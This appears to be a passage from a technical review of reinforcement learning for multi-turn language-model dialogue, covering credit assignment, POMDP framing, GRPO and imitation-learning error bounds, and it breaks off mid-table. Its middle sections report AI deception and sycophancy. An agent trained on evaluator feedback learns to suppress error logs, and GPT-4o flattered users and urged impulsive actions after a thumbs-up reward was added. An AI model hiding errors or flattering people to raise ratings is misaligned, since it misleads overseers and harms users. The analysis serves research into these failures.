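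Despite the paper's title, no people gave feedback in these experiments. Shani and colleagues say that the goal in the teaching task was to match Gemini's preferences. Gemini was instructed to favour clear and enthusiastic teaching, questions and active participation, and nobody tested whether a student had learned anything. The results are good evidence that feedback on whole conversations trains a policy to satisfy its judge's preferences better than feedback on single turns does, but they don't show whether those preferences are right.

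### Which turn earned the reward?

A reward given at the end of a conversation does not show which turns earned it. This is the credit assignment problem. For example, a dialogue agent may ask two excellent questions but give the caller the wrong ticket because of one speech recognition error. A method that penalises every turn equally will discourage the questions as well as the error.

The older systems averaged returns over many conversations. In the Monte Carlo method that Young and colleagues describe, the program represents the simplified belief space with 750 to 1,000 points and keeps an average return for each action at each point. After each conversation, it updates the averages for the actions it took. Good questions sometimes precede bad outcomes, but over 100,000 simulated conversations the effects of chance largely cancel out. A language model can't keep such averages because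 it rarely receives the same transcript or gives the same reply twice.

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for conversations in which the user's goal is hidden. It models the conversation as a POMDP whose state consists of the visible transcript and the user's goal, with a single reward R between 0 and 1 at the end. Its method, ITPO, derives a reward for each turn in three steps.

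1. A scoring model, which starts as a copy of the agent, rates every token (a word or piece of a word) in the agent's replies. The rating is β log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the scoring model gives the token, p₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a scaling constant.
2. The program adds up the ratings over the whole conversation and trains the scoring model until the total predicts R. Replies that tend to occur in successful conversations thereby become more probable under the scoring model than under the reference.
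3. The program adds up the ratings within each turn to get that turn's reward.

Single-token ratings were too noisy to use directly. In one tutoring conversation, the ratings of words such as "with" and "please" swung up and down throughout training. The total ratings for each turn settled early, and from the twentieth update the tutor's first reply had the highest total, which is consistent with the value of clearing up an ambiguity early.

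A normalised version divides the final reward among the turns. Turn k receives the share exp(Rₖ/η)/Σ exp(Rⱼ/η), where Rₖ is its total from step 3 and η here controls how unequal the shares are. With η = 1, turn totals of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so a final reward of 0.8 becomes 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. If the final reward is 0, every turn gets 0, so this method can't identify which turn caused the failure.

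The experiments used a small open model as the agent and a larger one to simulate the user. In the maths task the simulated student revealed the problem bit by bit, in the writing task the user had a target document in mind, and in the medical task the agent had to question a patient and reach a diagnosis. The table gives results for one of the three learning algorithms, the one that compares each conversation with others that start from the same prompt.

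| How the final reward reaches the turns | Maths accuracy (%) | Overlap with target document | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Whole reward to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalised | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

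The normalised version did best on all three tasks, though its lead was smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Wang, Chen and colleagues report a 34% improvement in maths over giving every turn the whole reward, but this is the gain in a combined score that also penalises long output. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, and more than half of the combined gain came from shorter replies. With another of the learning algorithms, plain ITPO solved no more maths problems than the baseline.

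They also asked three human experts to agree on the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The normalised rewards matched 48 of the 64 choices, where chance would give 16. Gemini 3 Pro, asked to judge the same turns, matched 58. So the learned rewards track something people recognise as quality, but a strong model judge tracks it better. The judge in the table was a much smaller model, because a stronger one would have been too slow and expensive to call throughout training. ITPO's advantage over a judge may therefore be mostly that it is faster and cheaper to run.

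### What the scorer cannot see

These credit assignment methods all assume that a final score is available, but in a real conversation there may be nobody who can supply one. The user knows the goal but may not know whether the answer is correct. The system may have a record of how it reached the answer, but it can't observe the goal. An outside rater with a transcript may have neither the goal nor that record.

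Even asking users whether they succeeded works badly. Young and colleagues write that many people answer "Yes" just to be polite, and others answer "No" because they expected something the system could never do. Paid volunteers recruited online also appear to rate their conversations inaccurately. Young and colleagues doubted that systems could learn well from real users until biometric sensors could measure their emotions.

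Politeness can change which policy scores best, as well as adding noise to the scores. Suppose half the callers who get the wrong ticket on the travel line say they are satisfied, and the system records 10 points for them instead of −10. A wrong ticket now scores 0 on average, and the best policy by the recorded scores is to ask once and issue the ticket, which records 7 points a call. The policy that waits until one city is two hearings ahead records 6.5, although it gets the ticket right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for asking once. Training on these scores would raise the service's ratings while making the service worse.

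*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the general case. In its model, the agent sees the full state, but the human evaluator sees only observations of it. From a sequence of observations o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s|o) about the sequence of states s, and prefers whichever observation sequence has the higher expected return under that belief. The evaluator therefore has the partial view that the agent normally has in a POMDP. RLHF that doesn't account for this learns G_obs, the expected return under the evaluator's belief, instead of the true return G.

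Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy that maximises G_obs can go wrong, both by comparison with a truly optimal policy. Under deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the policy's results by more than those of the optimal policy, and the policy scores higher. Under overjustification, the policy gives up some true return so that the evaluator underestimates its results less. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises G_obs but not the true return must show at least one of the two.

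In the main example, an agent installs software while the evaluator reads the log. If the evaluator tends to take a clean log as a good sign, training teaches the agent to suppress error messages. In another task, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log. If the evaluator suspects that a missing entry means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print long logs, even though nobody wants to read them.

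Deceptive inflation is easy to reproduce on the travel line. Suppose the system says only "Your ticket is booked", without naming the city, and callers assume it's the right one. Every call then scores 10, so the best policy by those scores issues a ticket at once without asking anything, even though its true return is 0.

A training method can't always correct for what the evaluator misses. If evaluators see everything, their comparisons determine the return of every sequence up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. If they see only part, the comparisons may leave the return undetermined, even when the training method knows the evaluators' beliefs exactly. Two outcomes that look identical to the evaluator affect the comparisons only through their average, so no amount of feedback can show which one the evaluator would prefer if they could tell them apart. Lang and colleagues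 call the remaining uncertainty about the return the ambiguity. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

They tried the correction in four settings of the software examples. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, though they attributed one of these to luck. They also calculated how suspicious the evaluator must be before the agent changes its behaviour. The simulated agents switched exactly where predicted in the first task, and in all but four cases in the second. But the evaluator was a formula, so these results test the mathematics and give little evidence about human evaluators.

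Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of language models, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when the evaluators had partial information or too little time. The proposed remedies are mostly untried. One is to mix many low-effort evaluations with a few laborious ones in which the evaluator sees everything. Another is to let evaluators question the model about what they missed, which requires a way to get honest answers.

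### User ratings and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

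OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards, including rewards for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

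OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI went ahead. The trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which overlapped with the new reward. If users like flattery, a trial that measures what they like will not show that flattery is a problem.

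This is the company's own early assessment, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI has not published a test with only the thumbs-up reward removed, so it is uncertain how much that reward contributed to the problem. Still, the case fits the theory well, because users who press the button can judge how an answer feels but can't yet see whether the impulsive decision it encouraged was a good one. The scale is also far larger than in the laboratory examples, though this was not a controlled test.

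OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published a few days earlier, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with harms that users notice later, but it would make credit assignment harder, because a rating given after weeks of use has to be divided among hundreds of replies. A system that learns to influence its users could also raise their long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies them.

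## How language-model training uses the formalism

Papers that train language models through conversation usually begin by defining a decision process, but they define the state differently. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to question the user before a "deep research" system spends perhaps half an hour reading the web and writing a report. In its POMDP, the state is the user's complete intent, which stays fixed throughout the conversation and which the model never observes. For example, a user who asks for a report on deep research systems may be a product manager who cares only about the commercial ones.

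*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a POMDP for agents that browse websites, search for information, play games and run simulated science experiments. The hidden state is the condition of the website or game.

In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a model to make sales calls for a food-delivery platform, for example to sign merchants up for a paid promotion. The model has to infer each simulated user's private concerns, which determine whether the user accepts, yet the paper defines a plain MDP whose states are transcripts. *SocialRL* (2026) also uses an MDP for conversations in which the other party has a private goal. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe bargaining, emotional support and charity appeals as a "partially observed interaction".

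| Work | Label | State | What the policy receives | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Li and colleagues | POMDP | The user's intent | The transcript | A clarifying question |
| Xi and colleagues | POMDP | The condition of the website, game or other environment | The state in the formula, the messages so far in the code | Reasoning followed by a command |
| Zhang, Gao and colleagues | MDP | The transcript | The transcript | A reply |
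| *SocialRL* | MDP | The transcript, scenario, agent's goal and persona information | The state | A reply, token by token |
| Ma and colleagues | Partially observed interaction | The transcript, task details and the simulated user's profile and mental state | The transcript and the task details its role may see | A strategy label and a reply |

Some of these definitions are looser than those in the older work. Luo, Li and colleagues list the probability of each user reply under transitions. But the user's intent is fixed in their setup, so the hidden state does not change. In a textbook POMDP, the probability of a reply given the intent would be the observation probability. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), by contrast, the intent can change at every turn. Xi and colleagues give no observation probability, discount or initial belief.

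### Why both labels can describe one problem

A policy can act only on what it has observed, all of which is in the transcript. The next transcript is the current one plus the agent's action and the new observation. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) calls such a record a complete information state and notes that it always lets us convert a POMDP into an MDP.

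*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) gives the formulas for the new MDP. Write h for the transcript and b(s) for the belief that it implies. Then

P(o|h,a) = Σ b(s) Σ P(s'|s,a) P(o|s',a)

R(h,a) = Σ b(s) R(s,a)

where the outer sums run over the possible hidden states s and the inner sum over the next states s'. Both formulas average over whatever the agent can't see. The earlier calculations for the two-city travel line already did this: after one "Boston", they gave a Boston ticket an average value of 6 points and a second "Boston" a probability of 0.68. An MDP with these numbers has no variable for the caller's true city, but its best policy is the same. As *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) notes, any policy that acts on the history produces the same distribution of histories in both models.

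The sales-call paper's use of an MDP is justified. The transition probabilities depend on the user's profile, which the agent can't see, but averaging over the profiles that remain plausible given the transcript removes that dependence.

A drawback of the conversion is that policies based on histories can grow exponentially with the horizon, whereas a belief state summarises the history adequately (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011). After ten questions on the travel line there are 1,024 possible transcripts but only 11 possible beliefs, because the belief depends only on how many times the system heard "Boston". In open conversation almost no transcript recurs, so what a language model learns from one conversation helps in another only because the model treats the two as similar.

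There is always an optimal policy that gives the same response to any two transcripts that imply the same belief about the hidden state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that language models generally lack this property because their output depends on the wording. "Boston, please" and "I need to get to Boston" should lead to the same action, but nothing in the model guarantees it. This matters for distribution shift because new users who differ from the old ones only in how they phrase their requests could still get worse service.

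Much of a transcript may also be useless. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that select what an agent should remember. Agents kept nearly the same success rate while their average input shrank by up to 71% on ALFWorld and up to 57% on ScienceWorld, two text-based benchmarks. In *PABU* (2026), the language model writes its own compact belief in text during the task, while *Agent-BRACE* (2026) trains one model to maintain the belief and another to act on it. Both methods learn the belief because the true probabilities needed to calculate it are unknown.

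### One round of training

Luo, Li and colleagues train their model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 alongside a language model for mathematics. The sales-call experiments used GRPO as a baseline. One round of GRPO in those experiments goes as follows.

1. The program samples a user profile. A simulated merchant has between three and six concerns, which the program draws from a bank of 89. The simulator receives the profile and the policy does not.
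2. The policy opens the call, the simulator replies, and they continue for at most 20 turns.
3. The simulated user accepts or rejects the offer, which scores the conversation +1 or −1.
4. The program collects a group of eight conversations and compares their scores. Each conversation's advantage is A = (r − μ)/σ, where r is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.
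5. The program makes the replies from conversations with positive advantages more probable and those from conversations with negative advantages less probable.

Suppose two of the eight users accept. The mean score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each successful conversation has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The group mean replaces the critic, a separate value-estimating network used in PPO, the older method on which GRPO builds. The mean works best when all eight conversations have the same hidden profile. Otherwise, a conversation can score above the mean because its user was easy to persuade.

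The update itself maximises, for each token that the policy wrote,

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, a token from a successful conversation stops earning credit once its probability has risen by 20%. This prevents a few lucky conversations from changing the model too much in one step.

If all eight users reject the offer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhang, Gao and colleagues consider this dependence on the policy's existing behavior a basic limitation. If a model rarely asks about a merchant's worries, GRPO has few examples of that behavior to reinforce. In their tests on merchant calls, GRPO raised the acceptance rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 20.2% to 28.0%.

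Nothing in the loop estimates how users behave, and the mathematics explains why it doesn't have to. The log-probability of a whole conversation is a sum of three parts: the log-probability of the hidden intent, of the user's replies given that intent, and of the policy's replies given the transcript. Only the last part depends on the policy's parameters θ. When we differentiate the expected score J, the other two drop out:

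∇J(θ) = E[ r Σ ∇ log π(a|h) ]

where the sum runs over the agent's turns. The program needs samples of what users say, but it never needs the probabilities. This is very convenient with language, for which nobody can write the probabilities down.

A policy trained with GRPO is harder to adapt than the factored POMDPs used in telephone systems. When callers moved to noisier phones, developers of those systems could update the model of the recogniser and keep everything else. A GRPO policy has no separate part to update, because what it learned about users is spread through its parameters. When the users change, developers have to collect new conversations and train the policy further.

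### Training on one question at a time

IntentRL applies GRPO to single questions instead of whole conversations. A language model first expands 50 research tasks into 2,347 dialogue turns, following a graph that specifies which questions make sense after which answers. For each recorded transcript, the graph supplies the intents that the next question should try to uncover. The policy proposes several questions, and each earns

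2 × (similarity to the closest target intent) + (format score)

where the format score is 1 for asking one thing, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. A single question with a similarity of 0.7 earns 2.4. The policy never has to weigh a question now against a better one later, because the designers have put that planning into the graph.

This first stage is static-context training. In the second stage, the trained model converses with a user simulator, and the program splits these conversations into single turns and adds them to the data. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the mixture, with penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions. A first repetition scores −3 even if its format is perfect. Luo, Li and colleagues call this stage online, but it is not fully interactive, because the new transcripts come from the first-stage model and stay fixed while the second model learns. The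 stage still brings the training transcripts closer to those the final policy will produce.

On recorded transcripts, question quality scored 2.43 with or without the second stage. In conversations with the simulator, the second stage raised the share of questions that hit a hidden intent from 23% to 36%, and the share of intents uncovered from 20% to 27%. Imitation of the recorded questions scored higher than GRPO on recorded transcripts but lower in conversation. A developer who tested only on recordings would have missed the second stage's improvement and wrongly chosen imitation over GRPO. This is good evidence of policy-induced shift, but part of the second stage's gain may come from learning the simulator's rules, since the simulator flags repeated and irrelevant questions both in the test and when generating training data.

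The questions also improved the final reports. The overall score for OpenAI's deep research system rose from 36.6 without questions to 40.3 with OpenAI's own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's. Some of that improvement comes from the test's design, because the simulated user's deeper intents are taken from the rubric for judging the reports, so good questions reveal the judging criteria to the research system. On a benchmark that uses profiles of real people instead, the personalisation score for Qwen's research system rose only from 5.73 to 6.17.

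### Is the formalism decorative?

None of the training above computes a belief state, so a sceptic can fairly ask what the POMDP is for. Xi and colleagues even write their policy as π(·|s), which conditions on the state that is supposed to be hidden. This mistake does no harm because their code builds each prompt from the messages so far, but that also suggests that the code hardly depends on the formalism.

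In *State-Centric Decision Process*, Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026) argue that websites, terminals and other language environments have no fixed set of states, because the distinctions that matter depend on the goal. Two browsing histories may be interchangeable for an agent writing a summary but crucially different for one paying for a purchase. A belief update requires a set of states and their transition probabilities, so it can't help an agent that has neither.

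This objection seems right for open-ended use, where nobody could list everything a user might want. It is weaker against training with a simulator, because the designer writes down each user's intent or concerns before the conversation starts. The hidden state is then an actual variable in the program, and the formalism helps the designer decide who should have access to it.

In IntentRL, the scoring program compares each question with the hidden intents, while the policy receives only the transcript. Ma and colleagues give the simulated user's mental state to the critic, which guides training, but not to the policy or the judge that scores the finished conversation. After training, the policy still works without the critic because its input never included the user's mental state. If the intent leaked into the policy's input, training scores would rise and the policy would learn to rely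 on information that real users don't supply. It would also stop asking clarifying questions, which are useful only when the intent is hidden. On the travel line, a system given the caller's city would lose a point for each question and gain nothing.

The sales-call experiments show how much access to the hidden state can matter during training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues run the same model twice on each transcript, once with the user's concerns in the prompt and once without. Training pulls the second model's token probabilities toward the first's, so the uninformed model learns from an informed copy of itself. For comparison, they used a teacher with 32 billion parameters that saw only the transcript. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on merchant calls:

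| Training | Offers accepted | Concerns resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| GRPO | 28.0% | 28.4% |
| Larger teacher, transcript only | 32.8% | 37.6% |
| Informed copy of itself | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| Informed copy plus rewards for outcomes and turns | 46.3% | 51.9% |

The informed copy was the better teacher, despite being an eighth of the size. But the simulated merchants accept only if the agent has resolved enough of their concerns, which favours any method that teaches the agent what those concerns are. Knowing the listed concerns might help less with real merchants.

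POMDP reasoning also exposes a danger in this method. The uninformed model best imitates its teacher by matching the teacher's average behaviour over all the users who fit the transcript. On the travel line, a teacher that knows the city issues the right ticket at once. A student that copies it will issue a Boston ticket half the time and an Austin ticket the other half, without asking. Its expected return is zero, compared with 5.9 for the best policy that has to ask. The remedy is to add a reward for the conversation's outcome, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues do. When they trained on imitation alone, language models judging the calls rated the agent more proactive but worse at communication and logic, and the researchers describe its style as overly aggressive. That would fit an agent acting on knowledge it doesn't have, though they didn't test this explanation.

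### Keeping an explicit user state

A few systems write down what they think the user's state is. PUMA, which Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Know You Before You Speak*, does so for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The hidden state is the client's stage: not yet seeing a problem, seeing it without a plan, or preparing to act. At each turn PUMA updates its belief q by minimising

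KL(q ‖ p) − E[log P(o|s)]

where p is the belief it predicted before the client spoke, KL measures how far q departs from p, and the expectation is over states s drawn from q. The solution is proportional to p(s)P(o|s), which is the ordinary POMDP belief update in another form.

PUMA then chooses the action with the lowest "expected free energy", which is the sum of the predicted remaining uncertainty about the client and the predicted shortfall between the client's response and the preferred one. A standard POMDP needs no separate term for uncertainty, because its expected reward already includes the benefit of the better actions that information makes possible.

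In practice, a language model carries out these steps by following prompts. One prompt tells it that it is an engine for Bayesian belief updating and asks for the client's stage, and another asks it to pick an action after considering what it still needs to learn. The model's parameters don't change, so PUMA tests whether an explicit belief helps a policy act and doesn't test a way of training one. The researchers removed parts of the system and ran each version with simulated clients:

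| Version | Clients who reached preparation | Average stages gained |
|---|---|---|
| Full PUMA | 75.9% | 1.62 |
| Without the belief | 62.1% | 1.41 |
| Without the model of how clients change | 62.1% | 1.45 |
| Without the free-energy choice of action | 62.1% | 1.41 |
| Without the client model or the choice of action | 55.2% | 1.35 |
| DIIR, the best competing system | 52.0% | 1.07 |

The percentages fit a test on 29 clients. If so, removing the belief lowered the count from 22 clients to 18, a difference that could easily be chance. The simulated clients also move through the same three stages that PUMA tracks, much as the simulated callers in early POMDP tests followed the system's own model of them. Luo, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not direct evidence of clinical effectiveness.

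Their tests on recorded counselling sessions don't depend on the simulator. On one set, PUMA named the client's current stage correctly in 68.9% of turns, compared with 66.7% for a model given the history in a long prompt, a difference too small to be conclusive on 427 turns. On 133 transcripts of real sessions, with different labels, PUMA was better at naming the client's current state (64% against 60%) and predicting the next one (53% against 43%), although the long-prompt model was four times as large. Explicit tracking therefore seems to help with prediction. The trial by van Niekerk and colleagues, in which 380 people used systems with and without uncertainty information, is still much stronger evidence that explicit tracking leads to better conversations.

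Jeong and colleagues instead have the agent build its own states. Before acting, the agent writes a condition that should soon be true, such as "The agent's inventory contains a metal pot". It acts, checks the result against the condition, and records the condition as a state if it holds. After repeated failures, it makes a new plan. On ScienceWorld, the method scored 59.2, compared with 47.9 for the best earlier training-free method, and its lead was larger on long tasks. Its results on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, are less informative because the program removed every option that broke a constraint before the model chose, so any choice would pass the check.

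In their ablations, Jeong and colleagues estimated the scores without the checking step instead of running the agent without it. They took the recorded runs, worked out what fraction of the steps had passed on the first attempt, and multiplied the original score by that fraction. By this estimate, the ScienceWorld score falls to 15.7, and the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two articles, falls from 67.2 to 16.2. The calculation assumes that an agent loses credit in proportion to its unchecked errors, but a real agent might recover from some of them or be led further astray.

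The method also records each condition as true, with no probability attached. Its check that the goal had been reached agreed with the correct answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue, which has longer chains of questions. Those error rates are high for a result the agent then treats as settled. The agent can easily verify that a pot is in the inventory, but when the uncertain fact is what a person wants, it has only that person's words to check against.

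## Error bounds for training on the wrong conversations

Any policy that learns from recorded conversations is exposed to policy-induced shift, as in the IntentRL tests. Several theorems bound the return it can lose this way. The oldest come from research on programs that learn to drive by copying an expert.

### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, a program observes an expert and learns to predict the expert's next action. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks a standard assumption of statistical learning, that test cases come from the same source as training examples, because the program's actions affect what it meets next. If it steers a car slightly off the expert's path, it reaches a part of the road that the expert never drove on, so it has no example of what to do there.

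Suppose a task lasts H steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the program departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε. Roughly, the chance of any mistake during the task is at most Hε, and in the worst case the first mistake brings the maximum penalty on every remaining step. If mistakes did no lasting damage, the excess would be at most Hε.

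*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do compound like this. A program predicts a sequence one output at a time. In training it always receives the correct previous output, but in use it receives its own. With an error rate of 5% and ten outputs, the example's formula gives an average of 2.07 wrong outputs, which is below the bound of 5 but above the 0.5 expected if errors didn't carry over.

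Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which changes where the training examples come from.

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy to imitate the expert.
2. The policy performs the task itself. In the early rounds the expert may take over some of the steps.
3. The expert goes through the situations that the policy reached and gives the right action for each.
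4. The program adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the excess cost is at most uHε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate on situations that the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to H. If mistakes are irreparable, u can be as large as H, and the guarantee is no better than before. On the travel line, a pointless question adds one point to the total cost and the conversation can recover, while a wrong ticket can't be undone.

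DAgger is harder to use in dialogue than in a driving game because it needs users, or a simulator, as well as an expert. A skilled operator could act as the expert by reading the learner's transcripts and writing the reply they would have given at each turn. But somebody has to respond to the learner to produce those transcripts.

Dialogue researchers have sometimes overstated these results. In *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write that a supervised dialogue model's chance of a mistake grows quadratically with the number of turns, but Ross and Bagnell proved only that it can't grow faster than that. The linear bound depends on having the expert's answers for situations the learner itself reaches, which Sun and colleagues' offline method doesn't have, but they credit the bound to the use of information about which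 state follows which. Their method did predict the next action better on four sets of recorded dialogues, with an average precision of 0.27 on a set of film recommendations, compared with 0.19 for ordinary supervised learning. But because the dialogues were recorded, the model never had to continue from its own mistakes, so the improvement is little evidence about how errors compound.

### A smaller bound for imitation

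The quadratic bound is partly due to older analyses measuring imitation by the share of individual steps on which learner and expert disagree. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which scores the learner by the probability it gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions. This is the usual loss for training language models to imitate text.

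Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner uses one policy for every step, and that the total reward lies between 0 and R. Let n be the number of recorded runs and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. The older argument limits the loss to about RH log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues reduce this to about R log|Π|/n, which doesn't depend on the horizon. If a reward arrives at every step, R itself grows with H, and so the loss grows linearly. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert during training can't improve the guarantee. (They think that querying probably does help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture.)

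In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The theorem assumes that the learner can reproduce the expert exactly. Its guarantee is weaker when the expert's choices vary, as a human operator's do, and with a reward at every turn, the number of recordings needed can then grow with the square of the horizon again. The theorem also concerns matching an expert, whereas reinforcement learning tries to do better than whoever produced the recordings.

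### Two bounds for dialogue

Wang and colleagues adapted the compounding argument to reinforcement learning in dialogue. They compare a trained policy π with another policy π', such as the one that produced the recorded conversations. Let εₜ be the distance between the two policies' reply probabilities at turn t, averaged over the transcripts that π' produces. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible replies, so it runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies with no reply in common. Let Δₜ be the same kind of distance between the two policies' transcript probabilities by turn t.

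1. Both policies start from the same opening messages, so Δ₀ = 0. Users respond in the same way to the same transcript, whichever policy wrote it, so users can't widen the gap. It grows at each turn by at most the difference in replies: Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + εₜ.
2. If no single reward is larger than R_max in size, the expected rewards at turn t differ by at most R_max(Δₜ + εₜ).
3. Adding up the turns counts ε₀ in all H of them, ε₁ in all but the first, and so on. With J for expected return, the result is

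|J(π) − J(π')| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) εᵢ

where i runs from 0 to H − 1.

The second bound keeps the policy fixed and changes the user. Let δᵢ be the distance between what a real user and a simulated user would say next, averaged over real conversations. The same steps give

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max Σ (H − i) δᵢ

If the error is the same at every turn, each sum equals the error times H(H + 1)/2, so the bound grows quadratically with the number of turns, H. For ten turns and an error of 0.05, the bound is 55 × 0.05 × R_max = 2.75 R_max. If the error really is that small, the bound is well below the largest possible gap of 20 R_max, which would occur if each of the ten rewards changed from −R_max to R_max.

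The simulator bound is a version of the "simulation lemma", a standard result about planning with an imperfect model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the usual versions are loose because they overestimate how errors in probability compound. The bound is similarly loose for dialogue because two conversations can diverge only once, but the sum keeps adding error after they have. If the error is 0.5 after every transcript, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 27.5 R_max for ten turns, which is more than the largest possible gap. Counting only the first divergence in each conversation gives 14.3 R_max.

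### What these bounds can and can't show

Both bounds assume a reward at every turn, but Wang and colleagues' experiments give a reward only at the end of the conversation. Step 2 then matters only for the last turn, and the gap is at most R_max Σ εᵢ. This bound grows linearly with the length of the conversation, so the quadratic growth that the paper emphasises does not apply to the training it reports. With ten turns and an error of 0.05 at each turn, the bound falls from 2.75 R_max to 0.5 R_max. If the final score runs from 0 to R_max, as accuracy does, the bound halves to 0.25 R_max.

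The bounds also treat gains and losses alike, because they limit the absolute size of the gap. Suppose the recorded system on the travel line issues a ticket after hearing the city once and averages 5 points. The best policy waits until one city is two hearings ahead and averages 5.9. After the first answer, the recorded system always issues a ticket and the best policy always asks again, so ε has its maximum value of 2 even though the change is an improvement. A trained policy can be much better than the recorded one only if the sum is large.

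The first theorem therefore can't show that static-context training does harm, since it applies regardless of training method, even to a policy that learned interactively. A more relevant quantity is the error in estimating the new policy's reward from recordings. The same proof shows that the reward a policy would collect on recorded transcripts differs from what it collects in its own conversations by at most R_max Σ Δₜ. A developer could use this bound to tell when it is safe to rely on recordings, but not to show that relying on them is dangerous.

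For language models, ε is also likely to be large because of differences that don't matter, since it compares whole replies. Suppose a reply contains 100 places where either of two words would do. One model uses the first word half the time and the other uses it 60% of the time, independently at each place. No user would notice the difference, but the distance between the models is about 1.4. Over ten turns, the bound becomes 77 R_max, nearly four times the largest possible gap.

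*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar difficulty inside the training software. The program that generates replies and the program that updates the model often assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Classical bounds on the resulting error grow with the square of the number of tokens, which makes them useless for long outputs. The paper derives bounds that grow with the length to the power 1.5, or linearly with the length. These bounds depend on the largest divergence at any single token, so the proposed method leaves a whole sequence out of training if the two programs' probabilities for it diverge too far.

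### Static and interactive training compared

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on two tasks, with conversations of up to seven rounds. In MATH-Chat, the model helps a simulated student with a hard maths problem, and the score is the share of correct final answers. In the other task, it helps a user revise a document, and the score is BLEU, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a target text.

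The static-context version learned from fixed conversations in which Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, had played the user. The interactive versions talked to a 7-billion-parameter simulator. One used a role-played simulator, a general model prompted to act as a user, and the other used a fine-tuned simulator, which Wang and colleagues had trained on the user turns of recorded conversations. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs, with 200 test items for each task.

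| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Document score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Static context | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Interactive, role-played simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
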